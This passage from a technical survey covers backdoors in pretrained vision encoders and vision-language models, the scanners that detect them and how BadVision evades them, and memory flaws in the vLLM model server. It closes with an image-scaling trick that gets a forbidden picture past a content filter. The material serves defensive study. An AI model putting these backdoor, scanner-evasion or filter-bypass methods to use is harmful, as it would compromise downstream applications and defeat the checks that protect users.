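The attacks on features described so far alter the input to an honestly trained network. An attacker can instead plant a backdoor in an encoder before developers download it. Every application built on that encoder may then inherit the backdoor, even if its developers train their own heads on clean data. The trigger may be as simple as a white square in one corner of a picture, and the attacker can add it to any picture without a new calculation. Quiring and Rieck had planted backdoors through training images that resizing altered, but in a single classifier rather than an encoder that many developers reuse.

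In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) presented the first backdoor attack on encoders trained without labels. Their attacker is either a dishonest provider or someone who takes a clean public encoder, alters it and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. The attacker never sees the developers' data and can't influence how they train their heads.

### How BadEncoder works

The attacker starts with a clean encoder $f$ and trains a copy of it, $f'$. This requires a collection $D$ of unlabeled pictures, a trigger $e$ and a reference image $r$ of whatever the heads should wrongly report, such as a truck. With one trigger and one reference image, the training minimises $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$, where

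$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big) \qquad L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, $x \oplus e$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights, both 1 by default.

Jia and colleagues call their two goals effectiveness and utility. For effectiveness, $L_0$ makes the features of every picture with the trigger match the truck's, and $L_1$ keeps the truck's own features unchanged, so that a head trained to recognise trucks still recognises this one. For utility, $L_2$ keeps the features of clean pictures unchanged.

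The attack needs all three terms. In one test, it succeeded on 99.73 percent of pictures with the trigger, but this fell to 59.15 percent without $L_1$ and to about 9 percent when either of the other terms was removed. Removing $L_2$ also cut accuracy on clean pictures from 76 to 50 percent, which a developer would notice.

### One encoder under several classifiers

Jia and colleagues trained small ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 or STL10 and planted backdoors aimed at classifiers of traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects. They made six backdoored encoders and built three classifiers on each, 18 in all, to check accuracy on clean pictures. They also attacked two publicly released encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and one that Google had trained on ImageNet. The last two columns of the table show how often the classifiers gave the attacker's label to pictures with the trigger.

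| Encoder | Classifier | Clean accuracy, original → backdoored encoder | Attacker's label, original encoder | Attacker's label, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | traffic signs | 81.84 → 82.27% | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| | house numbers | 58.50 → 69.32% | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| | everyday objects | 76.14 → 76.18% | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| Google | traffic signs | 76.53 → 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
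| | house numbers | 72.55 → 73.77% | 32.28% | 99.93% |
| | everyday objects | 95.66 → 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
| CLIP | traffic signs | 82.36 → 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| | house numbers | 70.60 → 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| | everyday objects | 97.09 → 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |

The rates for house numbers are high on the original encoders because the attacker's digit is also the most common one. In the tests with small encoders, clean accuracy on house numbers rose by 8.5 to 10.8 points, perhaps because the extra training improved the features for this noisy dataset. In the other 12 classifiers, clean accuracy changed by less than one point, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

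The attack depends on whether the developer's classifier head recognises the reference image, which the attacker can't control. With three different truck photographs, the success rates were 99.73, 11.64 and 0.23 percent. The last two were low because the classifier misclassified those photographs. Using all three together gave a success rate of 99.24 percent.

One encoder could also carry backdoors for three classifiers at once, with success rates of 93 percent for traffic signs and 100 percent for the other two. Each classifier had its own trigger, a square of a different colour in a different place. One download can therefore compromise three applications, but the result does not show how often a single altered picture would mislead all three.

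### Detection and segmentation heads

The BadEncoder paper tests the attack only on classification. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it succeeded in 73.71 percent of cases when the encoder was used for classification, but in 0.40 percent when it was used for object detection. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks link the attacker's label to the trigger together with its background. This works for a classifier, which judges the whole picture, but not for a detector, which has to locate an object within it.

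Pre-trained Trojan plants a backdoor in a backbone by adding 1,300 pictures to ImageNet, about 0.1 percent of the training set. Each picture shows only the trigger on a plain white background and has the label "banana". The trigger also has a banana-like texture, because heads for different tasks all rely on simple features such as texture. The attacker wants an object detector built on the backbone to report a banana wherever the trigger appears.

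The researchers then took the developer's role, froze the backbone and trained new heads on it. On COCO, with four target classes, the attack succeeded in 86.64 to 99.00 percent of cases for detection and 88.90 to 99.60 percent for instance segmentation. Seven older attacks succeeded in less than 7 percent of cases. The detector's accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

A banana-textured patch might also fool a detector without the backdoor, and the COCO results for this backbone include no control to test for this. The study does report one for a larger transformer, where the trigger worked in 0.70 percent of cases without the backdoor and 52.90 percent with it. Success rates were lower in other tests, at 37.60 percent when the encoder was trained without labels and 10 to 12 percent for detectors that locate cars in three dimensions.

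For instance segmentation, the researchers defined the goal as a false box together with a false mask, so both outputs failed on the same picture. Mask R-CNN, the network they attacked, predicts each mask inside a box it has already chosen, which makes this joint failure less impressive. The same kind of backdoor also reached a 100 percent success rate in ImageNet classification, but nobody counted how often the label, box and mask were all wrong on one picture.

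Newer work hasn't filled this gap. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports success above 90 percent for every variant of its backdoor in the Segment Anything Model, but only for segmentation. *Context is the Key* (2024) comes closer to a multi-task test. It uses one vision transformer that learns its task from examples supplied with the picture, and a backdoor trained on a combination of tasks that included segmentation carried over to all the tasks tested. BadEncoder's 0.40 percent on detection contradicts the claim in a survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), that one compromised encoder spreads its backdoor to all downstream tasks.

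### Vision-language models

The best evidence that one trigger can disrupt several tasks comes from vision-language models. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) planted backdoors in CLIP and EVA, the encoders that supply image features to LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, respectively. Both vision-language models keep their encoder frozen.

The BadVision attack uses a faint perturbation as its trigger instead of a visible square. The perturbation is the same for every picture and changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The attacker first searches for a perturbation that moves the clean encoder's features towards those of the target image, then trains the encoder to bring them closer still. Because the perturbation has already moved the features part of the way, the encoder's weights need less change.

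Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful when the model's caption described the main content of the target image, such as a cat lying on a carpet. Across five datasets, the success rate was 100 percent for LLaVA and 98 to 99 percent for MiniGPT-4. Without a backdoor, a universal perturbation of the same size succeeded 10 to 53 percent of the time on LLaVA and at most 3 percent on MiniGPT-4.

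LLaVA was also tested on eight benchmarks for captioning, question answering and deciding whether an object is present. The trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6 percent, while scores on clean pictures dropped by only 1.4 on average. With the trigger, accuracy was 14.73 percent on open-ended questions and 54 percent on yes-or-no questions, the latter close to guessing. Since the encoder supplies features of the same false scene each time, the model can describe that scene consistently throughout a conversation, and a second question may not expose the error.

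The training took eight hours and 5,000 pictures. The backdoored encoder then worked equally well in a larger LLaVA, with no further training.

### Scanning for a backdoor

Scanning a finished classifier can miss a backdoor in its encoder if the backdoor's target isn't one of the classifier's classes. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) built three classifiers on one backdoored encoder whose target was a house number. Two standard scanners flagged the house-number classifier but missed the backdoor in the other two. Jia and colleagues found that one of those scanners missed the backdoor even in classifiers that included the target class.

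Feng and colleagues built DECREE, which checks the encoder directly for backdoors. A backdoored encoder produces almost identical features for pictures that contain the trigger. In one example, adding the trigger raised the average similarity between pictures' features from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. The trigger is unknown, so DECREE searches for the smallest patch that makes the features of different pictures nearly the same. It reports a backdoor if the patch is smaller than a tenth of the maximum possible size.

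In a test on 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders, the detector DECREE missed three backdoors and raised two false alarms. For attacks aimed at a reference image, however, the test included only backdoors that worked at least 99 percent of the time, and weaker ones may be harder to find. DECREE can also miss triggers spread over the whole picture. An attacker who knew the method evaded it on one encoder, but this reduced the attack's success rate from 99.9 to 69.9 percent.

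BadVision evades DECREE without that loss. It also trains the encoder to react to perturbations other than the trigger as the clean encoder does, so DECREE's search finds no small patch. DECREE raises an alarm when an encoder scores below 0.1. The two encoders with a BadVision backdoor scored 0.220 and 0.498, while every encoder with a BadEncoder backdoor in the same test scored below the threshold.

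Another option is to check each picture as it arrives. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a picture bit by bit and tracks how its features change. The features of a clean picture change gradually, while those of a picture with a trigger barely change until enough of the trigger is covered, then change abruptly. Huang and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods for several kinds of encoder, and the check needs no training data. However, by default it divides the picture into 256 patches, covers them one at a time and uses the first three quarters of the sequence. This takes about 190 passes through the encoder for every picture, which would hardly be practical for a car or robot to run on each frame.

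### Fine-tuning the encoder

Further training on clean data can overwrite a backdoor. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the later stages of their backdoored ResNet-50 for detection, the success rate of the Pre-trained Trojan attack fell from 88.20 percent to below 20 percent after six passes through the data. They claim in the paper's ethical statement that full fine-tuning removes the backdoor, but their experiment always left the first two stages frozen, and the attack still sometimes succeeded.

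As with adversarial perturbations, this remedy means giving up the shared encoder. Repair methods for other tasks are immature. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes repairing backdoored detectors with limited clean data as largely unexplored.

*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) presents a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the attacker plants a backdoor and suppresses it before release, and fine-tuning then activates it. A clean scan of the downloaded encoder is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuned version is safe, so it makes sense to scan again after fine-tuning.

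### Where the weights came from

Jia and colleagues say their attack works only if the developer takes an encoder from an untrusted source. *DSBA* (2026), a successor that generates a different trigger for each picture, has the same limitation. Downloading from the original publisher and comparing the file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents, protects against altered copies republished by a third party. It doesn't help if the publisher is dishonest or if someone poisoned the pictures the publisher collected from the internet.

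Security checks on model files mostly look for malicious code. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), researchers have found files on public model hubs that run such code when a program loads them. Safer file formats and scanners address that problem, but they can't recognise harmful behaviour stored in the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes backdoors in a model's design rather than its weights. It cites the compromise of LiteLLM, a software library for connecting programs to language models, as evidence that attackers tamper with trusted AI components.

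None of these studies documents a backdoored image encoder in real use. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and Feng and colleagues had to build most of their test collection because few backdoored encoders were public. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because an encoder with a well-made backdoor passes accuracy tests, and BadVision also evaded the one scanner its makers considered suitable.

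## Image and video decoders in model servers: the vLLM flaw of 2026

A code-execution attack exploits a bug in the software around a model, and it can happen before any model receives an image. Perturbations and backdoors mislead the model itself while that software works as intended.

Before a model can use a JPEG or video file, a decoder must unpack it into pixels. The decoder uses numbers in the file, such as the picture's width and the number of colours, to calculate how much memory to reserve and where to write. An untrusted sender can set those numbers.

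Most common decoders are in C or C++, fast languages that don't normally check whether a program writes outside the memory it has reserved. Programmers have to add those checks themselves, and it is easy to miss one in a large library. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counted 1.37 million lines of C and C++ in OpenCV, the vision library whose resizing functions came up earlier.

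*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data, in OpenCV's reader for BMP images. The reader reserved 1,024 bytes for a palette of 256 colours, at four bytes each, but took the actual number of colours from the file without checking it. If that number was 1,000, it could write 4,000 bytes, and the last 2,976 would overwrite whatever came next in memory. If the overwritten data helps determine which instructions the program runs next, an attacker can use it to take over the program. The researchers took over a sample Caffe classifier this way with a crafted image.

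### A leaked address and a heap overflow

vLLM is an open-source *model server*, a program that keeps a model loaded and answers requests from many users. On 2 February 2026, its developers disclosed CVE-2026-22778, a way to take over the server through the media it processes. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.

The attack combines two flaws. MITRE's catalogue entry *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026) describes the one in vLLM. When a user submitted an invalid image, the Python imaging library PIL raised an error, and vLLM sent the user the error message, which disclosed an address in the *heap*, the part of memory that a program reserves for data while it runs.

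The address matters because operating systems place the parts of a program at random positions in memory, a protection called *address space layout randomisation*. An attacker who can overwrite memory must therefore guess where to find anything useful, and a wrong guess will often crash the program. According to the catalogue entry, the leak reduced the number of possible guesses from about 4 billion to about eight.

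The other flaw is a heap buffer overflow in the JPEG2000 decoder of FFmpeg, a media library bundled with OpenCV. JPEG2000 is an image format, but a video can also store its frames in it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* identifies the overflow as CVE-2025-9951. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists FFmpeg versions before 8.0 as affected. It dates from 9 September 2025, so the flaw had been public for nearly five months when the vLLM advisory appeared.

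A decoder flaw can persist after a fix exists. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for version 24.04 of the operating system, but marks 18.04, 20.04 and 22.04 as "backport too intrusive", meaning that adapting the fix to their older FFmpeg would change too much. Updating the operating system's FFmpeg also doesn't update the copy bundled inside OpenCV.

### Affected versions and severity

The flaw affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1, which fixes it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), which summarises the project's advisory, states that servers that don't run a video model, such as those that run only text or still-image models, aren't affected.

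An attacker needed little more than a server running a video model. A default installation required no login, and even if the operator required an access key, one route into the server processed the request before checking the key. Red Hat explains that the server automatically fetches and decodes a video from an address in the request, so nobody at the victim's company has to open a file.

The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. For a flaw whose direct effects stay within one system, the score is the sum of up to 5.9 points for the damage and up to 3.9 for the ease of the attack. This flaw gets the maximum for both because an outsider could attack over the network without logging in and take full control of the system. The score doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

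It also describes the two flaws combined. The leak alone wouldn't let anyone run code. *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the decoder flaw alone a score of 7.2. That score uses version 4.0 of the scoring system, which has a different method, so the 2.6-point difference doesn't measure how much the leak added.

The flaw also affected other products that include vLLM. The catalogue entry lists 11 affected packages in Red Hat's AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI. Red Hat had no workaround that met its own standards, so its customers needed the update.

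### What control of the server allows

An adversarial perturbation corrupts the answers about the image that contains it. An attacker who gains code execution in the server can also interfere with other people's requests, because their pictures, questions and answers pass through the same serving process. The attacker can read an uploaded picture, replace it before it reaches the encoder, or rewrite the answer after the model produces it. This can continue until the operator discovers the break-in and removes the attacker.

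Hardening an encoder against every perturbation doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a memory flaw, because the attacker doesn't have to fool the model. Xiao and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an attacker could use such a flaw to overwrite a classifier's result or make the program skip the model altogether.

A flaw in Ollama, another model server, suggests what the attacker might find in vLLM's memory. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that outsiders could read the server's memory, which might contain access keys for other services, the operator's system prompts, and current users' conversations. It could also contain tool output from any coding assistant connected to the server. The Ollama flaw only let an attacker read memory, whereas someone running code inside vLLM could also change it.

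The damage may spread to other machines. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes how an attacker who controls one server in a cluster could run code on the others, steal models or install cryptocurrency miners. How far an attacker gets depends on the serving process's permissions and on whether a sandbox separates that process from other systems.

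### Crashes that stop every task

A malicious file can also stop a server without taking it over. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes a crafted one-pixel image that shut down vLLM servers running a model with the Idefics3 vision design. The flaw affected versions from 0.6.4 up to, but not including, 0.12.0. Every user of the server lost service, though the attack produced no false labels or captions.

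Another flaw let one way of submitting a video bypass vLLM's limit on the number of frames, which was 32 by default. According to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, a single request with thousands of frames could use up the server's memory. A decoded frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 6.2 megabytes, so 32 frames need about 200 megabytes and 10,000 need about 62 gigabytes. The flaw lasted until version 0.19.0, so upgrading only to 0.14.1 prevented the takeover but still let a video with too many frames exhaust the server's memory.

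### A cache that confused two images

In 2025, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw that could cause the server to treat two different images as the same. vLLM stores what it has computed for an image and reuses it when the same image arrives again. It identified repeated images by a *hash*, a short value calculated from the image's data.

According to MITRE's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-46722, vLLM computed an image's hash from only its raw pixel values, leaving out its width, height and colour mode. A 30 by 100 pixel image and a 100 by 30 pixel image therefore got the same hash if their pixel values came in the same order, and the server could use the result stored for one image when processing the other.

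Different pictures can produce the same list of values when a program reads their pixels row by row. For example, six grey pixels with the values 1 to 6 can be arranged in two rows of three, with the 4 directly below the 1, or in three rows of two, with the 3 below the 1. The program gets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 for both.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) warns of incorrect cache matches and possible data leaks. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* adds that an attacker could put a misleading entry in the cache and cause unexpected output. Any task that used the wrong entry would then work from the wrong picture, even though the uploaded file was harmless. An image-scaling attack also makes tasks work from the wrong picture.

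This would be difficult to exploit in practice. Two unrelated photographs almost never contain the same values in the same order, so an attacker who wanted to corrupt the answers about someone else's picture would need to know its exact pixels. The attacker's image would also have to be a rearrangement of those pixels, which limits what it could show.

The flaw's severity score is only 4.2, partly because the attack is complex and requires an account. The score is also based on a rating of no effect on data integrity, which is hard to reconcile with Red Hat's warning about unexpected output. The flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.7.0 up to but not including 0.9.0.

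### Has anyone exploited the takeover flaw?

No public report of a real attack using CVE-2026-22778 had appeared by autumn 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation on 3 February, only a day after the disclosure. Orca Security also lists no confirmed reports, but notes that technical details are public. *vLLM 0.8.3*, an entry in Pentest-Tools' vulnerability list, records that the flaw isn't in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

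Attackers have quickly targeted a flaw in similar software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the image loader in LMDeploy, another model server, fetched pictures from any address without checking whether the address belonged to a private network. The security company Sysdig saw the first attack on one of its decoy servers 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw was disclosed in April 2026. In eight minutes, the attacker used the image loader to search the network behind the server, including databases and Amazon's metadata service, which gives a cloud machine data about itself and temporary access credentials.

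The LMDeploy flaw was in fetching the image, not decoding it, so the attacker didn't have to corrupt memory. That may be why it was attacked so soon, while the vLLM attack needs two flaws and a video model. Attackers have also exploited LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many language models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that CISA confirmed this in June. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September CISA added flaws to its catalogue in both LiteLLM and Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses.

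The lack of reported attacks on vLLM is only mildly reassuring, given how interested attackers are in AI servers. Operators may mistake a failed attack for an ordinary crash and may not notice a successful one.

### Earlier flaws in AI frameworks

The vLLM flaw belongs to a long series of flaws in the image libraries that AI software uses. In 2017, Xiao and colleagues examined the deep-learning frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch and the packages they depended on. They found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers. Eleven of the 15 were in OpenCV, and two were in other image libraries. One of those two was a heap overflow in libjasper, which decodes JPEG2000, the format involved in the vLLM flaw.

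Most of the 15 flaws could only crash or hang a program, but the Caffe demonstration showed that some allowed a takeover. Caffe itself had about 127,000 lines of code and depended on 137 other packages, so developers who used it also relied on many libraries they had probably never examined.

The researchers found these flaws mainly by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many malformed inputs and watching for failures. Many fuzzing tools look for inputs that make the program run new parts of its code. This is less useful for testing the neural network itself, because nearly every image goes through the same layers and calculations.

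Lai and colleagues later studied five frameworks and libraries on a much larger scale, with data up to January 2023:

| Framework or library | Vulnerabilities identified | Official CVE entries |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 407 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 35 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 1 |
| Caffe | 70 | 0 |
| Keras | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 3,049 | 443 |

These numbers don't rank the projects by safety. The researchers searched code changes for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "validate", then reviewed the results by hand. Their total may include many faults that an attacker could never reach. TensorFlow was the only one of the five to maintain its own security advisories, which probably raised its count. Caffe's lack of official entries doesn't mean its users were safe, since Xiao and colleagues had found 13 numbered flaws in libraries it used.

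The study covers far more than decoders, but its examples include decoder flaws. One involved PNG images and memory the program had already released. Another, in OpenCV, could allow code execution when a program loaded an image from a remote source.

Different model servers can have the same flaw even if they don't share a library. In 2025, The Hacker News reported that the security company Oligo had found nearly identical unsafe code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and two other servers. The code unpacked messages from a network, and a malicious message could make it run an attacker's instructions. In at least a few cases, developers had copied the code from one project to another. A company that runs two different servers as backups for each other may therefore lose both to the same flaw.

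## Isolating decoders and keeping one agreed image

A server that opens untrusted files can isolate the decoder from anything valuable in case it has a flaw. The vLLM flaw of 2026 was so serious because the decoder ran in the process that handled everyone's requests. Isolating it would have limited the damage from a malicious file. Isolation does not, however, ensure that the filter, the models and a human reviewer all judge the same picture.

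### A decoder that can only return pixels

*The Rule Of 2*, a security guideline for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, describes the basic design. A process with few privileges turns a PNG file into a plain bitmap, and a more privileged process reads only the bitmap. PNG is a complicated format whose C decoder has had memory flaws. A bitmap is a block of pixel values with its size and a short description, so the code that reads it can be simple.

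In a model server, the main process would receive the file and pass its bytes to a decoder process that has no network access, access keys, model weights or other users' data. Suppose the decoder returns a picture and reports that it is 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with three one-byte colour values per pixel. The main process checks both dimensions against its limits, then accepts the picture only if it contains exactly 3,145,728 bytes. The limits need a minimum as well as a maximum, because a one-pixel image was enough to crash some vLLM servers. If decoding fails, the decoder should return a fixed error code, since free text could leak a memory address, as vLLM's error message did.

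GNOME, a Linux desktop, has an image loader called glycin that works much like this. It starts a separate process for each image file, and that process can read only the necessary parts of the file system and has no direct network access. Glycin also caps the process's memory, allows only listed requests to the operating system, and withholds environment variables, where servers often keep access keys. The process returns the pixels through shared memory, which glycin seals against further changes. Without the seal, a hijacked decoder could return a valid size, wait for the check, and then change the size before the main process uses it.

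An attacker who takes over such a decoder still controls the pixels it returns. This gains them little if the process handles only their own file, because they could have uploaded the false picture directly. But if the process goes on to decode other people's files, the attacker can read and replace those too. One process per file is therefore safest, and one per customer is a compromise that needs fewer processes.

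### Android's media service after Stagefright

Android made a similar change after researchers disclosed a series of flaws in its media library, libstagefright, in 2015. The library ran in a single process, mediaserver. According to *Hardening the media stack* (Austin and Vander Stoep, 2016), that process could reach the camera, microphone, phone, Bluetooth and internet, so a malicious video could give an attacker access to all of them.

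Android 7.0 split mediaserver into several processes. For example, only the camera process could use the camera. The code that parses files moved into sandboxes with few or no permissions, so an attacker who took over libstagefright could no longer reach the microphone, photos or internet without finding another flaw. According to Android's *Media framework hardening*, phone makers had to adapt their own media code to the new structure.

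Google also made many of the flaws harder to exploit. Most were *integer overflows*, in which a sum grows too large for the space that stores it and wraps around to a small number. A 32-bit number wraps at 4,294,967,296. If a program reserves memory for 100 bytes plus another 4,294,967,290, it gets only 94 bytes, and copying the first 100 bytes into that space overwrites the memory after it. Android's compiler added a check after such sums that stopped the program if one had wrapped. Austin and Vander Stoep write that these checks prevent the majority of the reported libstagefright flaws. One flaw had survived its original patch because the patch compared numbers of different sizes.

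This account comes from Google's own engineers, and it compares what an attacker could reach before and after the split but doesn't count real attacks. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) also warns that attackers routinely use one flaw to take over a sandboxed process and another to escape the sandbox.

### The Rule of 2

Chromium's rule allows code to have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy input, a language without memory safety, and high privilege. Developers can therefore make a decoder safer by removing any one of them. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019. In March of that year, all but about 5 of 130 public critical flaws in Chromium were obviously due to memory corruption.

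The vLLM flaw involved all three properties, because FFmpeg, a C library, decoded a stranger's video in a process with access to every user's requests. Writing vLLM mostly in Python, a memory-safe language, didn't prevent the flaw. Chromium's guideline describes the same problem on Android, where a Java class for reading images doesn't count as memory-safe because it only wraps C++ code.

A public server usually has to accept untrusted files, so its developers have to reduce the decoder's privileges or rewrite it in a memory-safe language. The rule is hard to follow, and according to the guideline, Chromium still breaks it in places. For example, its network process on Windows is written in C++ and has no sandbox by default.

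### Isolation inside one process

A separate process needs its own memory, and exchanging data with it takes time. RLBox, a tool developed for Firefox, can instead confine a library within the browser's own process. It compiles the library so that its code can't jump to other parts of the program or access memory outside a fixed region.

The browser must still treat whatever the library returns as untrusted. A JPEG decoder, for instance, may return the number of bytes to skip, and a hijacked decoder could return a number that moves the browser past the end of its data. RLBox marks every value from the library as tainted, and the program won't compile until the programmer has handled it. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the work took an average of just over two days and about 180 lines of code per library. Writing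 the checks was the hardest part, and a wrong check can undo the protection.

They applied RLBox to six libraries, including the JPEG and PNG decoders, and compared both kinds of isolation with ordinary Firefox:

| Cost | Inside one process | Separate process |
|---|---|---|
| Page loading time | +3% | +13% |
| Peak memory | +25% | +18% |
| Decoding time, most JPEG images | +23 to 32% | less than +41% |
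| Decoding time, most strongly compressed JPEG images | about +80% | about +140% |
| Decoding time, PNG images | +2 to 49% | less than +15% in most cases |
| Time to create a sandbox | about 1 ms | about 2 ms |
| Memory per sandbox in a scaling test | 1.6 MB | 2.4 MB |

The large percentage increases for strongly compressed images are small in absolute terms, adding less than 1.5 milliseconds. The figures for separate processes depend on careful engineering. Narayan and colleagues reserved a processor core for the sandboxes and let them check continuously for the next call. A simpler version increased page loading time by 167 percent.

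The simpler version was slow because the browser and the JPEG decoder call each other repeatedly as the image arrives. A model server that already has the whole file can send it and receive the whole picture in one exchange, so its overhead may be lower. The 2 milliseconds needed to start a new process are also few compared with the 293 milliseconds that the shared backbone of the driving system in the opening section needed for one frame. For web pages with many images, however, the researchers found that one sandbox per image added too much overhead, so they let images from the same source share one.

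These measurements come from a prototype. The version of RLBox that shipped in Firefox 95 and 96 covered five modules for fonts, spelling, audio files and XML, but no image decoder. Mozilla said that some components were too sensitive to slowdowns for this approach.

### Decoders in memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language removes most of the flaws that a sandbox would have to contain. WhatsApp responded to Stagefright by using its own C++ library to detect malformed MP4 videos before the phone's vulnerable software opened them. That library also had to read untrusted files, so Meta (2026), which owns WhatsApp, built a new version in Rust, a memory-safe language. Meta's developers compared the two versions using *differential fuzzing*, which feeds both the same unusual files and looks for differences.

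According to Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp rolls out new protections against advanced exploits and spyware* (2026), WhatsApp replaced 160,000 lines of C++ with about 90,000 lines of Rust in a library that runs on billions of devices. This shows that a rewrite is possible at a large scale. But the library was originally written to check and format videos, and a complete video decoder may be harder to replace without losing speed.

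Rust code can contain sections marked "unsafe", in which the compiler enforces fewer rules. Chromium accepts such sections only if they are small, documented and enclosed by safe code, so that a reviewer can verify them. Memory safety also doesn't prevent a video with too many frames from exhausting a server's memory. GNOME (2025) combines Rust with a sandbox in glycin. Existing programs can use glycin without changes through GNOME's older image library.

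### What AI servers do

Current AI servers have some parts of an isolated decoder, but mostly for reasons other than security. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes one process that receives requests and loads media, and others that hold the model weights and run on the graphics processors. This split is meant to organise the work and increase throughput. It gives users' data little protection from a decoder flaw, because the process that loads media also receives the requests and returns the answers.

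The protections in vLLM's *Security* guide are mainly limits. By default, vLLM rejects downloads over 256 megabytes and images over about 179 million pixels, and operators can restrict the websites from which it fetches media. The guide describes no sandbox for the decoder. However, vLLM's *Renderer APIs* explains that operators can run preprocessing on a separate server without a graphics processor. That server could run with few privileges, but it also handles the text of each request, so an attacker who took it over might still read users' prompts.

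NVIDIA's Dynamo, which distributes requests among model servers, comes closer to the design. *Parallel Media Decoding* describes an optional mode in which a Rust frontend decodes the image and sends only pixels to the model server. NVIDIA recommends this mode for speed and doesn't present it as a security feature. The frontend also fetches files from the internet, and by default it decodes JPEGs with libjpeg-turbo, a C library. A setting switches to a Rust decoder, which would remove one of Chromium's three risk factors.

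Moving the pixels takes little time. In a test on one machine, over an ordinary network connection, Dynamo's default settings added about 0.7 milliseconds for 3 mebibytes, the size of a 1,024 by 1,024 colour picture, and 3 milliseconds for 12 mebibytes. An operator who doesn't need images can avoid the risk entirely by leaving media input off, which is the default for Dynamo's vLLM workers according to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*.

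### Why a sandbox doesn't stop misleading pixels

Running a nearest-neighbour resizer in a sandbox or rewriting it in Rust would not stop a scaling attack, because the resizer would still copy exactly the pixels that the attacker had altered. Its arithmetic is correct, and its output has the expected size. A sandbox limits what a program can access, but this attack relies only on the program's normal output.

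Chromium's guideline tells developers to treat data as untrustworthy even after safe parsing. Conversely, area averaging prevents hidden pictures, but a careless C implementation of it could still contain a memory flaw.

### A filter at 224 pixels and a model at 1,024

Suppose a website uses a filter to block forbidden pictures and passes the accepted files to a vision-language model. The filter resizes each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, while the model resizes it to 1,024 by 1,024. Both use nearest-neighbour resizing, starting from the top-left pixel.

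Suppose an attacker has a forbidden picture of 7,168 by 7,168 pixels, from which a filter copies every 32nd pixel along each direction and a model copies every 7th. The attacker writes a beach photograph into the 50,176 pixels that the filter copies, about 0.1 percent of the total. The filter receives only the beach and accepts the file. The filter and the model copy the same pixel only once every 224 pixels along each direction, so only 1,024 of the model's 1,048,576 pixels come from the beach photograph. The model receives the forbidden picture almost intact, and both programs may correctly describe the images they received.

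Area averaging in both programs would stop this trick, but the programs could still produce different results. Letters 14 pixels high in the model's copy are about 3 pixels high in the filter's, so the model can read a forbidden message that the filter can't, even if the attacker has hidden nothing.

Transparent images can look different to a model and a human reviewer even without resizing. By default, vLLM replaces transparent pixels with white. Black text on a transparent background is then legible to the model, but a reviewer whose image viewer has a black background cannot see it.

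### Giving everyone the same result

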